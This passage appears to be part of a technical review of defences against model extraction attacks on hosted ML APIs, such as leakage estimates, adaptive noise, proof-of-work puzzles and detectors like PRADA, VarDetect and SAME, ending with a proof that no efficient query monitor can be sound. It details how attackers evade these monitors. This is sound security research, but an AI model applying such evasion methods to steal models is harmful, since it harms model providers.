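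A large service cannot check every possible group, since there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five users from just 1,000. Kesarwani and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which starts with the user who knows most and repeatedly adds whoever raises the joint score most until the group reaches the required size. Choosing five users from 1,000 this way takes 4,990 evaluations. The search can miss the best group, particularly when two users know little separately but a lot together. This can happen because the summary holds only one range for each input in each leaf, so two users with small boxes in opposite corners of a leaf would presumably get a joint box that covers nearly all of it.

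A joint score of 90% doesn't show that A and B are working together. Two honest loan brokers with different kinds of clients would produce the same figure. On a service with thousands of customers, some group of five will probably cover most of a small tree by chance. A provider can use the estimate to choose which accounts to compare, but would need other evidence to accuse anyone.

### How the estimates did on BigML

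Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on four of the BigML trees that Tramèr and colleagues had attacked: the tax, happiness, email importance and steak trees. The simulated attackers either sent random queries or used the 2016 method of working through the tree leaf by leaf. The validation sets were 5% to 10% the size of the original data.

Coverage tracked the fidelity of the attackers' copies more closely than information gain did. Against the leaf-by-leaf attack, information gain overestimated fidelity at first and came closer later. This attack records one leaf at a time and ignores whatever else the answers reveal, while the monitor's tree uses all of that information. A cleverer attacker could perhaps have built a copy as good as the early estimate from the same answers. The researchers could not use coverage on the steak data, which has several categorical inputs.

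In one experiment, ten users attacked a tree at the same time. After 1,000 queries from each, the extraction status was 28% for a single user, 51% for a group of three and 69% for a group of five. If the three users had learned entirely different things, their group would have reached 84%, so what they learned overlapped considerably.

All the simulated users in these experiments were attackers, so the results don't show how often the monitor would flag honest customers. A provider would need to know that rate before choosing a threshold. The version published in 2018 extended the tests to neural networks.

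### Noise that grows with the estimate

*ML Defense* (Hou, Qian and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a provider with such an estimate refuse queries rather than only send a warning. The system builds a compressed description of what a user has collected and compares it with a description of the training data. Once the two are too similar, it rejects further queries. If users might be colluding, it treats all of them as one user, so a popular service could end up refusing everyone, including honest customers.

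*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the estimate to decide how much noise to add to each answer. The noise comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits what answers reveal about the records behind them. A smaller privacy budget, written ε, means more noise. An earlier defence used the same ε for every query, however much the user had already learned. Yan and colleagues showed that this fails because random errors cancel out when someone averages enough answers. Copies of models protected this way still agreed with their targets on more than 80% of test cases, as did copies of models that rounded their scores to two decimals.

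Their own monitor doesn't train a substitute tree. It treats each query and its answer as a row of numbers and calculates how strongly this row correlates with the rows of the training data. It also subtracts what the user's earlier queries already contained, so that it doesn't count the same information twice:

**Leakage of a query = (correlation with training data × information in training data) − (correlation with earlier queries × information in earlier queries)**

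"Information" here means entropy. As with coverage, the monitor totals the leakage for each class, divides it by the information in that class and weights the classes by their frequency.

The owner chooses a total budget ε and a leakage limit L. If a user's leakage so far is x, the next answer gets the budget

**εₙₑₓₜ = (3ε / 2L) × √(1 − x/L)**

This falls slowly at first and then steeply, reaching zero at the limit. The table uses L = 10 and ε = 20/3, the values Yan and colleagues use to illustrate the formula. The last column applies these values to the earlier defence, which protects two-class models by sometimes flipping the label of inputs near the border between the classes.

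| Leakage so far, as a share of the limit | Budget for the next answer | Chance that the label is the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 79% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 70% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 61% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

At the limit, both labels are equally likely. The full algorithm also accounts for the budget used by earlier answers, so the noise can grow faster than this.

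Yan and colleagues compared their monitor with the one by Kesarwani and colleagues on a logistic regression model that recognises spam. They set both to raise an alarm at 60%:

| Queries sent | Fidelity of the copy | Estimate by Yan and colleagues | Estimate by Kesarwani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 800 | 69.90% | 60.74% | 29.47% |
| about 1,700 | 89.94% | 82.38% | 60.04% |

The older monitor raised an alarm only when the copy already agreed with its target about nine times in ten. It had to represent a logistic regression as a decision tree, and decision trees approximate logistic regressions poorly. But the percentages in the table are not directly comparable. With two classes, even a copy that guesses at random agrees with its target about half the time, so fidelity starts near 50% when a user has learned nothing, while the leakage estimates start near zero.

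The newer measure also doesn't calculate exactly what an attacker needs. Its formula doesn't guarantee the theoretical maximum of the leakage, which Yan and colleagues describe it as seeking. The equation-solving attack of 2016, for example, works with random inputs that don't resemble the training data. It is safer to treat the measure as an indicator that tracked fidelity well in these tests.

With adaptive noise, the copies stayed between 50% and 60% accurate, little better than guessing. The noise also made the answers less accurate for honest customers. After 20,000 queries, the protected models were between about 84% and 96% accurate, depending on the budget and the leakage limit. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the defence slows extraction but does not prevent it, and that it works less well for models with many inputs. The right amount of noise is also hard to know in advance.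 *Caliber* (2026) points out that the effect of distorted outputs on a copy depends on the model's architecture, so providers have to tune such defences by hand for each model.

### Charging users in computing time

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, left the answers unchanged but required the user's computer to solve a puzzle before the API released each one. The puzzle gets harder as the user's queries reveal more about the model than a normal customer's would.

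To estimate how much a query reveals, the provider splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model, called a teacher, on each part. The teachers then vote on the label for each query. If nearly all agree, no single training record can have made much difference to the answer, so the answer reveals little about any one record. If the vote is close, the answer depends more on particular records and reveals more about them. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers for pictures of handwritten digits and of house numbers, and 50 for CIFAR-10.

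Differential privacy turns this into a number by asking how easily random noise could change the winner. If the winning label has n* votes, each other label i has nᵢ votes, and the noise added to every count has standard deviation σ, the chance that another label wins is at most

**½ × Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ)**

The standard function erfc falls quickly from 1 towards 0 as its input grows from zero. With 250 teachers and σ = 10, a vote of 130 to 120 gives a chance of 24%, a vote of 150 to 100 gives 0.02%, and a vote of 240 to 10 gives practically zero. The system calculates a privacy cost from this chance and adds it to the user's total. The noise is used only in this calculation, so the user gets the real model's unaltered answer.

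The puzzle is a version of HashCash, a scheme that Bitcoin also uses. The server sends a piece of text, and the user's computer has to find an ending that makes the hash of the whole text start with k zeros. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of bits, so the only way to find such an ending is by trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the server can still check the solution with a single calculation.

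The puzzle's difficulty depends on how far the user's total cost is from the expected total for a legitimate user with the same number of queries. If the difference is x, the time the puzzle should take is proportional to 1.0075ˣ, so it doubles each time x increases by about 93. The provider chooses the base, which Dziedzic and colleagues set so that a legitimate user would never need more than twice the original time.

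The table shows how many times longer each kind of user took with the puzzles than without them. The percentages are the accuracies of the attackers' copies. The target models were 99.4%, 96.2% and 95.6% accurate.

| Who sent the queries | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Attacker with unrelated pictures | 289 (98.7%) | 40 (92.5%) | 174 (87.8%) |
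| Attacker with synthetic inputs | 19 (95.2%) | 4.8 (95.3%) | 9.2 (87.2%) |
| Attacker with pictures of the right kind | 1.14 (99.5%) | 1.03 (97.2%) | 1.24 (91.7%) |

The defence most slows attackers who query with unrelated pictures, because the teachers often disagree about a picture that belongs to none of their classes. But even a 174-fold slowdown may not stop them. On CIFAR-10, it raised the time for 30,000 queries from 8 minutes to 24 hours, which is not long to wait for a copy that is 87.8% accurate. The defence lengthened the attack with synthetic inputs from about 4 days to 34 days.

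The attackers with pictures of the right kind got the most accurate copies and were slowed no more than honest users. They sent 8,000 ordinary pictures in random order, then trained on the answers together with an equal number of unlabelled pictures. Their queries looked just like a legitimate user's, so no measure based on the queries alone could have told them apart. Their advantage came from data and training methods that the provider never saw.

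In these experiments, legitimate users sent random pictures of the kind the model was built for. An honest customer with unusual data, such as a hospital with a new type of scanner, might send images on which the teachers disagree, and would then get the same hard puzzles as an attacker. Customers with slow computers also wait longer than those with fast ones.

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and chose queries that it would score as revealing little. This didn't help attackers who used the kind of pictures the model was trained on, because the scores hardly differed, but it sometimes worked with unrelated pictures. In a variant that calculated the score from a query's nearest neighbours in the training data, an attacker who knew the exact scores copied the house number model with 88.3% accuracy and needed only 16% more time than without the puzzles.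 An outsider would not normally know these scores, since computing them requires the training data.

The system tracks how much each account has learned in total, so an attacker with many accounts can keep each total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested assessing every query separately in that case, but left this for future work.

### What the numbers mean

The four measures answer different questions and require the provider to have different things.

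| Measure | What a high number means | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (Kesarwani and colleagues) | A tree trained on the user's answers sorts known cases almost as well as the original | A labelled validation set and all the user's queries |
| Coverage (Kesarwani and colleagues) | The user's queries span most of the possible inputs | The leaf each query reached, and the volume and frequency of each class |
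| Correlation (Yan and colleagues) | The user's queries and answers resemble much of the training data | The training data and all the user's queries |
| Privacy cost (Dziedzic and colleagues) | The user's answers depended heavily on particular training records | Dozens or hundreds of extra models, and records of normal use |

The two measures can give different ratings to the same query. An ordinary photograph of a cat rates as revealing on correlation because it resembles the training data of an animal classifier, but its privacy cost is close to zero because the teachers all label it a cat. A photograph of a brick wall would probably have a low correlation and a high privacy cost. Both measures have some justification, because typical pictures are the best material for training a substitute, but attackers who lack them send odd ones.

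Unlike these numbers, the ceiling in bits is a guaranteed limit on what a user has learned. But it is the same for any two users who have sent the same number of queries, so it can't be used to tell which one is suspicious.

### Why tree measures don't carry over to large networks

Coverage works for a decision tree because the tree divides the inputs into a modest number of boxes, each with a single answer. A neural network instead divides them into regions with complicated shapes, and nobody can list all the regions of a large model.

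Volume also stops being a useful measure when there are many inputs. A box that spans 80% of the range of each of two inputs covers 64% of the space. With 37 inputs, as in the tax data, it covers 0.03%. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a box that spans 99% of the range of each would cover about four parts in 100 trillion. Nearly all possible pictures are meaningless noise, so an attacker could copy the useful behaviour of a network while covering almost none of the space.

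Information gain has a different problem. The monitor can train a tree on a network's answers, but if the tree can't imitate the network, its progress is a poor measure of what an attacker with a better substitute could learn. The monitor would have to train a network for every user instead. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tries to make coverage usable by measuring it inside the model. The last layers of an image classifier represent a picture as a list of features, and pictures of the same class cluster together. *QUEEN* trains a small extra network to reduce these features to two dimensions, then draws a circle around the centre of each class. The circle's radius, d, is the average distance of the class's training pictures from the centre.

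Each query inside the patch then covers a small circle, unless it overlaps one that the user has already covered. A query at distance z from the centre has the sensitivity

**s = ½ × erfc((z − d) / d)**

which is 0.92 at the centre and 0.5 at the edge. With a basic radius r for the small circles, the user's cumulative score for a class is

**(r² / d²) × Σ s²**

Once the score passes a threshold, the system falsifies the confidence scores to mislead a substitute trained on them. The calculation is simple, but the map drastically simplifies the network's features. The system also distorts the confidence scores, but not the label, for any query outside the patches from the start, so a customer with unusual pictures gets less reliable confidence scores.

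These methods all assume a fixed set of classes, but a language model writes long texts, and there is no obvious way to record what a user has covered. Computing privacy costs would also be impractical. It made the provider's own work two to nine times as long even for small image classifiers, and nobody is likely to train 50 extra copies of a large language model to do it. Researchers still use the idea of coverage, however. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes CAP, a defence by Kulkarni and colleagues that takes coverage into account when it distorts the outputs of language models adapted to particular tasks.

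### Leakage per query in 2025 and 2026

Newer work on language models tries to measure what one answer reveals, not how far one user has got. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, define the leakage as the mutual information I between an answer and a secret. This is the average number of bits by which the answer reduces one's uncertainty about the secret. If the secret has K equally likely values and the attacker accepts a probability ε of getting it wrong, the attacker needs at least

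**((1 − ε) × log₂(K) − 1) / I queries.**

Here ε is an error rate, not a privacy budget. The model at the start of the report has 101 parameters and 3,232 bits. If each answer revealed half a bit about it, an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of error would need at least 6,397 queries. The formula resembles the ceiling in bits, but it uses the information an answer actually carries about the secret, which makes the limit tighter and much harder to calculate. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated I for attacks such as recovering a hidden system prompt, but did not test it on copying a model. Most attackers who copy language models want an ability rather than a particular string of bits, so there is no single secret to define.

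Another group of measures estimates how useful the scores are for distillation. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) considers a classifier safe from distillation if a student trained on its outputs does no better than one trained without them by a standard method. It measures how much the outputs vary among inputs with the same label. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models by measuring how much the logits reveal about the preceding text beyond what the correct next token reveals.

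This measure is zero if the API returns only that token, so it measures the extra leakage from scores rather than the total leakage. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, written solutions passed on nearly all of the gain in mathematics even though they contain no scores. Fang and colleagues also consider it infeasible to estimate the relevant information directly for a language model. They instead train a small student on the outputs and look at how its parameters change, so the result again depends on the chosen substitute.

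It has become unclear what counts as one query. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, notes that a single request for an explanation may make the service run its model many times. For language models, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) therefore describes an attacker by the total number of queries, the number of different prompts available, and what the interface allows. A provider can count queries and distinct prompts, but these counts don't measure how much the user learned from the answers.

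## 2018 to 2024: recognising the queries of an attacker

A measure of leakage rises for every busy customer, including those who aren't trying to copy the model. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) expected the early monitors for decision trees to raise many false alarms, because an honest customer can explore a large part of the possible inputs. Instead of estimating what a user has learned, they and several other groups asked whether the user's queries look like those of someone copying a model. A detector of this kind needs a description of normal traffic, a score for how far a user departs from it, and a threshold.

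*Fraternal Twins* (2017) had already tried to recognise an attacker's queries to decision trees. An attacker who searches for a tree's thresholds sends many queries close to the borders between leaves, while honest customers rarely do. The monitor marks a margin around each border and computes a ratio that measures how heavily a user queries these margins. The ratio never exceeded 0.2 for honest query sequences on any data set, and the monitor blocked the 2016 tree attack almost immediately. Like coverage, this method doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their borders are too complicated.

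### PRADA: distances between queries

PRADA compares a customer's queries only with each other, so it needs no knowledge of the model or its training data. The distances between randomly chosen pairs of points in a bounded space, such as a cube, roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest customer's pictures to behave similarly. Attackers who manufacture their inputs control the distances between them, often unintentionally. If an attacker alters 100 real pictures by the same small amount, the distances between the new pictures and their originals cluster around one value.

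The monitor handles each query as follows:

1. The target classifies the query, for example as a "7".
2. The monitor measures the distance from this query to every stored query from the same customer that was also a "7", and records the smallest.
3. If this smallest distance is above a cut-off, the monitor stores the query too. The cut-off is the average of the recorded distances within the stored set minus one standard deviation, and it never falls. This keeps near-duplicates out of the store.
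4. Once the customer has more than 100 recorded distances, the monitor sets aside those more than three standard deviations from the average and tests whether the rest follow a bell curve. It repeats the test after every query.

The test is the Shapiro–Wilk test, which statisticians commonly use for this purpose. It sorts the distances from smallest to largest and calculates

**W = (Σ aᵢ × dᵢ)² / Σ (dᵢ − average)²**

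where dᵢ is the i-th smallest distance and the weights aᵢ come from a standard table. W is close to 1 if the distances fit a bell curve and lower if they don't. The monitor raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ.

This example uses eight made-up distances per customer, although PRADA would collect more before testing. An honest customer's distances are 5, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11 and 13. An attacker sends two real pictures, which give distances of 9 and 13, and then six altered ones, which each give 3. The weights for large and small distances differ only in sign, so we can pair the largest distance with the smallest, the second largest with the second smallest, and so on, and multiply the difference within each pair by that pair's weight.

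| | Weight | Honest customer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest | 0.6052 | 8 | 10 |
| Second largest minus second smallest | 0.3164 | 4 | 6 |
| Third largest minus third smallest | 0.1743 | 2 | 0 |
| Gap between the middle two | 0.0561 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum of the gaps | | 6.46 | 7.95 |
| Weighted sum, squared | | 41.7 | 63.2 |
| Σ (dᵢ − average)² | | 42 | 104 |
| **W** | | **0.99** | **0.61** |

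With δ = 0.95, the honest customer passes and the attacker sets off the alarm.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two neural networks, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and one for German traffic signs (GTSRB). They ran four attacks against them. One was the strongest 2016 attack on neural networks that they could run, which starts with random noise, then searches for the borders between classes. The other three altered real pictures: a 2017 method by Papernot and colleagues, and two new methods called T-RND and COLOR. When T-RND was not stopped, its copy of the digit model reached a fidelity of 97.9% after about 100,000 queries.

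To represent honest traffic, they simulated 30 customers who each sent 6,000 inputs chosen at random from one collection: pictures of the kind the models classified, American postal digits, Belgian traffic signs or random noise. They split each customer's queries into 120 batches of 50 and counted each batch with at least one alarm as a false positive. The table shows how many queries each attacker had sent when the alarm went off.

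| Target | δ | False positive rate | 2016 attack | Papernot and colleagues | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not tested |
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, without the car test | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

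The monitor usually detected an attack shortly after the attacker switched from real pictures or random noise to synthetic images. It missed T-RND on traffic signs at the two lower thresholds because the distances between the attack's queries happened to resemble those between pictures of real signs.

Raising δ to 0.94 caught T-RND but also set off a large number of false alarms for one kind of honest customer, a self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 pictures each. Distances are small within a sequence and large between sequences, much like the attacker's distances in the example above. Because of these false alarms, the 0.1% in the table leaves these cars out. Juuti and colleagues conclude that a provider perhaps can't rely on PRADA in every setting. They suggest running a trial period with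 only honest customers and choosing the highest δ that causes no false alarms.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% can affect many customers, because the rate is per batch. If false alarms were independent across batches, about 11% of customers would trigger at least one over 120 batches. In practice, false alarms would probably be concentrated among fewer customers, because each test uses a customer's whole history.

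The monitor takes few resources to run. The stored pictures took up 1 to 30 megabytes for a customer with 6,000 queries. After an alarm, the provider can block the customer or quietly return the second or third most likely class, which would make a substitute trained on the answers less accurate.

PRADA's definition of normal traffic includes random noise, and PRADA did not flag noise in these tests. The equation-solving attack of 2016 sends only random inputs, and it would usually have copied a two-class logistic regression before PRADA started testing.

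### SEAT: pairs of similar queries

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how alike two pictures are. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt slightly to the side changes many pixels a lot, although anyone would call it the same picture. *SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021), short for "similarity encoder by adversarial training", replaced pixel distance with a learned one. Its encoder is a neural network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered inputs, should keep the lists for an original and its altered copy close together. The monitor then looks for unusually similar pairs among an account's queries.

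*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the underlying assumption that the queries in an extraction attack differ from honest ones in how similar they are to each other. Attackers who start with a few real pictures and produce thousands of variants do send similar queries, but so do some honest customers, such as the self-driving car or a shop that submits several photographs of each product.

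A monitor that counts similar pairs of queries also has to allow for the number of queries each customer sends. A customer with 1,000 queries has 499,500 pairs, and one with 10,000 queries has nearly 50 million. If one pair in 100,000 is similar by chance, the first customer has about 5 similar pairs and the second about 500. A fixed limit on similar pairs would therefore eventually flag every large customer, unless the monitor compared only recent queries.

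The provider also has to decide how similar two queries must be to count as a match. A looser standard catches more attackers but also flags more honest customers. Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied this choice for monitors that protect against a related attack, in which someone sends many variants of an input to find one the model gets wrong. They derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of methods for comparing inputs. Better encoders can improve the balance, but some trade-off between misses and false alarms remains.

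By 2026 researchers were also testing PRADA and SEAT on traffic to language models.

### Attackers with ordinary photographs

PRADA and SEAT look for signs of manufactured queries. In 2019 Orekondy and colleagues presented Knockoff Nets, an attack that instead sends unaltered photographs from a public collection. The photographs don't have to show the things the target was built to recognise. A learning algorithm chooses which ones to send next, based on how useful earlier ones were.

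Querying a model with photographs mostly unrelated to its task is a better way to copy it than most of the older methods. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) gave attackers 100,000 queries each against models that classify clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. Copies made with random noise were 25%, 69% and 51% accurate, respectively. Copies made with ImageNet photographs were 81%, 94% and 93% accurate.

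According to Pal and colleagues, PRADA can't detect attacks of this kind. The photographs are real and differ from one another in natural ways, so the distances between them don't reveal the attacker. A monitor that searches for near-copies should have the same difficulty.

These attackers can be recognised because their photographs are off-topic. Atli and colleagues showed in 2019 that a provider can defend against such attacks by detecting the unsuitable pictures. Pal and colleagues object that this detector assumes access to the attacker's own collection, which a provider wouldn't have. Other detectors train on a substitute collection of off-topic pictures, but Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *SAME* that these work poorly when the real attacker's pictures differ much from the substitutes. VarDetect and SAME, the two detectors described next, need neither collection because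 they learn only from the provider's own data.

### VarDetect: comparing recent queries with the training data

Pal and colleagues built VarDetect around an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The first compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the picture from that list. VarDetect's list has 32 numbers, so each picture becomes a point in a 32-dimensional space, called the latent space.

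An ordinary autoencoder is not trained to separate honest queries from suspicious ones. Pal and colleagues therefore made a set of outliers by mixing random noise into the training pictures, and trained the autoencoder to place training pictures around the point where all 32 numbers are 0 and outliers around the point where they are all 5. In their experiments, an attacker's pictures landed towards the outliers, as they had hoped, although the autoencoder had not been trained on any.

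The monitor keeps each user's last 100 queries and compares their positions with those of the training pictures. It uses a standard measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a set A of queries and a set B of training pictures,

**MMD² = average K(a, a′) + average K(b, b′) − 2 × average K(a, b)**

Here K measures how close two points are. Pal and colleagues used a K that equals 5 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two sets are identical, the three terms cancel and the MMD is 0. If the sets are very far apart, the last term is close to 0 and the MMD can be at most √(5 + 5), or about 3.2.

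Unlike PRADA, VarDetect can detect when a user has sent only random noise or only photographs unrelated to the model's task. It does not flag individual queries. Pal and colleagues argue that honest customers sometimes send odd pictures too, and that an alarm for each one would overwhelm the security team.

They simulated two kinds of honest customers. One sent pictures of the classes the model knew, and the other sent similar pictures of classes it had never seen, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. The attackers sent random noise, altered real pictures or ImageNet photographs. The outcome depended on the threshold:

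| MMD threshold | Honest users who set off an alarm | Attackers who set off no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Those with unfamiliar clothes or traffic signs | None |
| 0.50 | None | None |
| 1.00 | None | ImageNet photographs, on traffic signs and house numbers |
| 1.50 | None | The same, plus altered pictures on traffic signs and house numbers |
| 2.50 | None | All |

At 0.5 the monitor separated honest users from attackers perfectly on all three data sets. However, Pal and colleagues report only whether each kind of user set off an alarm. They don't give a false positive rate for a large, varied group of customers, some of whom would surely fall between the two kinds tested.

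They then let VarDetect block attackers automatically at a threshold of 0.25 and measured the accuracy of the copies:

| Target | Random noise | Altered real pictures | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, unprotected | 25.3% | 84.7% | 81.1% |
| Clothing, with VarDetect | 7.6% | 75.5% | 12.2% |
| Traffic signs, unprotected | 69.1% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Traffic signs, with VarDetect | 5.2% | 54.1% | 6.7% |
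| House numbers, unprotected | 50.7% | 71.1% | 92.6% |
| House numbers, with VarDetect | 14.6% | 41.4% | 15.7% |

The monitor almost completely defeated the attack with ImageNet photographs. A copy that guesses at random among the ten kinds of clothing is right 10% of the time. The monitor did much less against attackers who altered real pictures, whose copies lost only nine percentage points of accuracy on clothing. These attackers start with pictures of the right kind, so the few answers they get before the alarm are presumably already useful.

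The experiment's threshold of 0.25 was so strict that the provider would also have blocked honest customers who sent pictures of unfamiliar clothes or traffic signs. Pal and colleagues suggest that when a change in customers' data causes a false alarm, the provider can add the new pictures to the autoencoder's training set and retrain it.

### SAME: judging each query alone

Any monitor that keeps a history for each account can miss an attacker who uses many accounts. Xie and colleagues therefore designed SAME ("sample reconstruction against model extraction") to score each query separately, without storing anything about the user.

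SAME uses a masked autoencoder, which hides parts of a picture and tries to rebuild the whole from what remains. The provider trains it only on the target model's training pictures, so it rebuilds similar pictures well and others badly. A large error therefore suggests that a query is unlike the training pictures.

The error doesn't reveal slightly altered real pictures, which the autoencoder rebuilds almost as well as the originals. For these, SAME has a second model, which the provider trains to give the same answers as the target while looking at the rebuilt pictures. On normal queries the two models agree. When someone has altered a picture to shift the target's answer, they tend to disagree. With x for the query and x̂ for the rebuilt picture, the score is

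**S = α × ‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α) × ‖target's answer to x − second model's answer to x̂‖²**

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Made-up numbers with α = 0.5 show why both are necessary:

| Query | Rebuilding error | Disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal picture | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Off-topic picture | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Altered real picture | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The provider can refuse queries with high scores or demand a harder computing puzzle for them, as in the scheme by Dziedzic and colleagues.

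Xie and colleagues tested SAME on digits and CIFAR-10 against three attacks. One altered 200 real pictures, one was Knockoff Nets with a similar public collection, and one generated inputs from scratch. The table shows the false positive rate per query if the provider sets the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the attacker's queries.

| Target | Altered pictures | Knockoff Nets | Synthetic inputs |
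|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (4,000 attack queries) | 28.5% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (10,000 attack queries) | 58.2% | 44.1% | 8.0% |

On CIFAR-10, SAME had a false positive rate of 44% against Knockoff Nets, compared with 60% for the best older method in the comparison. SAME also left the target model unchanged, while the two older methods retrained it and lowered its accuracy from 83.3% to between 80% and 81%. But a false positive rate of 44% is far too high for refusing queries. If 100 of 10,000 queries came from an attacker, the monitor would flag 95 of them and about 4,370 honest queries, so 98% of the flagged queries would be honest.

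The Knockoff attacker in this test used CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in the same style as CIFAR-10 but with different classes. The ImageNet photographs that VarDetect caught easily looked much less like clothes, traffic signs or house numbers. The comparison is rough because VarDetect based each decision on 100 queries and SAME on only one. Still, a detector that looks for off-topic pictures must get worse as the attacker's pictures look more like the customers'. If both are of the same kind, the detector has no difference to detect, as Dziedzic and colleagues had already found with their puzzles.

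Adding up the scores for each account would help. SAME would flag about 95 of 100 queries from the Knockoff attacker and about 44 of 100 from a typical CIFAR-10 customer, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But a customer with unusual pictures would also get far more than 44 flags, and the provider would again have to keep a history for each account.

*FDINet* (2023) addresses attacks spread across several accounts. It measures how far the features that the target model computes from a query deviate from those of its training images. Queries produced by the same attack strategy deviated in very similar ways, so a provider could use this similarity to find accounts that may be working together, even if none of them looks suspicious on its own.

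### What it costs to adapt

An attacker who knows about a monitor can try to get around it. Three of the monitors faced such attackers in their designers' own tests:

| Monitor | Result against attackers who adapted to it |
|---|---|
| *Fraternal Twins* | With 41 times as many queries, attackers still couldn't extract the whole tree |
| PRADA | Attackers needed at least 4 to 11 times as many queries |
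| VarDetect | Attackers needed roughly 4 to 7 times as many queries |

The figures for PRADA are lower limits, because Juuti and colleagues calculated them without producing the inputs. Four simple ways of producing such inputs failed. For VarDetect, the range comes from attacks that the monitor still caught at its strict threshold, so evading it can take more queries than that. On the clothing model, attackers who sent 20 times as many queries went unnoticed. In every setting that Pal and colleagues tested, attackers with full access to VarDetect's encoder failed to disguise their pictures.

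These increases would have cost an attacker little. The most expensive case for PRADA took about 110,000 queries, which would have cost $11 at Amazon's 2016 price. The increases matter more if the provider also limits queries per account, or if queries are expensive. Xie and colleagues did not report a test of SAME against an attacker who knew about it.

### A limit on what a monitor can guarantee

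Each of these detectors did well against the attacks its designers had in mind, but new attacks then exposed its gaps. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, describe this as a game of cat and mouse in which neither side has any rigorous guarantee. Their work was mainly about a biologist who wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its behaviour, but has to run the experiments in a laboratory where anyone can watch. They asked whether the biologist can choose experiments that teach the onlookers nothing useful. The same question arises in model stealing, with an attacker in place of the biologist, a hosted model in place of the molecule and an extraction monitor in place of the onlookers.

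A covert learning algorithm has to satisfy two conditions:

- **It learns.** With high probability, it produces a model that is almost as accurate as the best one of the chosen type, such as the best small decision tree.
- **It hides.** A simulator that has seen only random examples of the target's behaviour can generate a fake record of queries and answers, and no efficient program can tell it from the real record.

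Under the second condition, the attacker's carefully chosen queries look just like random ones to anybody with a realistic amount of computing power.

Whether this is possible depends on an assumption from cryptography called learning parity with noise. Suppose a secret rule picks out some of the bits in a string and reports whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. If the rule picks the second and fifth bits, the answer for 01101 is "even", because both bits are ones. Given enough correct answers for random strings, solving linear equations reveals the secret rule. If some answers are wrong at random, the equations contradict each other. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the rule in that case when the strings are long, and cryptographers assume that none exists. Canetti and Karchmer constructed a covert learning algorithm for decision trees of polynomial size, which grow no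 faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. Their construction relies on a strong version of the assumption, which also rules out some algorithms far too slow to count as efficient.

In 2023 Karchmer turned this into a theorem about every monitor that tries to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a monitor is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can reconstruct the model. Karchmer proved that if the strong assumption about noisy parities is true, no efficient monitor that meets a basic form of completeness can be sound for all models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. The same attack works against every such monitor, and the attacker doesn't need to know which one the provider uses or react to anything it does.

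Suppose a monitor wrongly stops 1% of honest clients, whose queries are random, but stops 30% of covert attackers. Then anyone could distinguish covert queries from random ones by checking how often the monitor raises an alarm. By assumption, no efficient program can do this, so the monitor must stop almost exactly 1% of the attackers too. To catch most of them, it would have to turn away most honest clients.

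Rules about the response format don't help here. The attack uses complete queries and needs only a two-way label in return.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee because a monitor that protected every model would have to protect these decision trees. Restricting the guarantee to neural networks would not help, since a neural network can compute anything a decision tree can. The theorem applies to any monitor that runs efficiently and looks only at queries, whatever measure of distance or similarity it uses.

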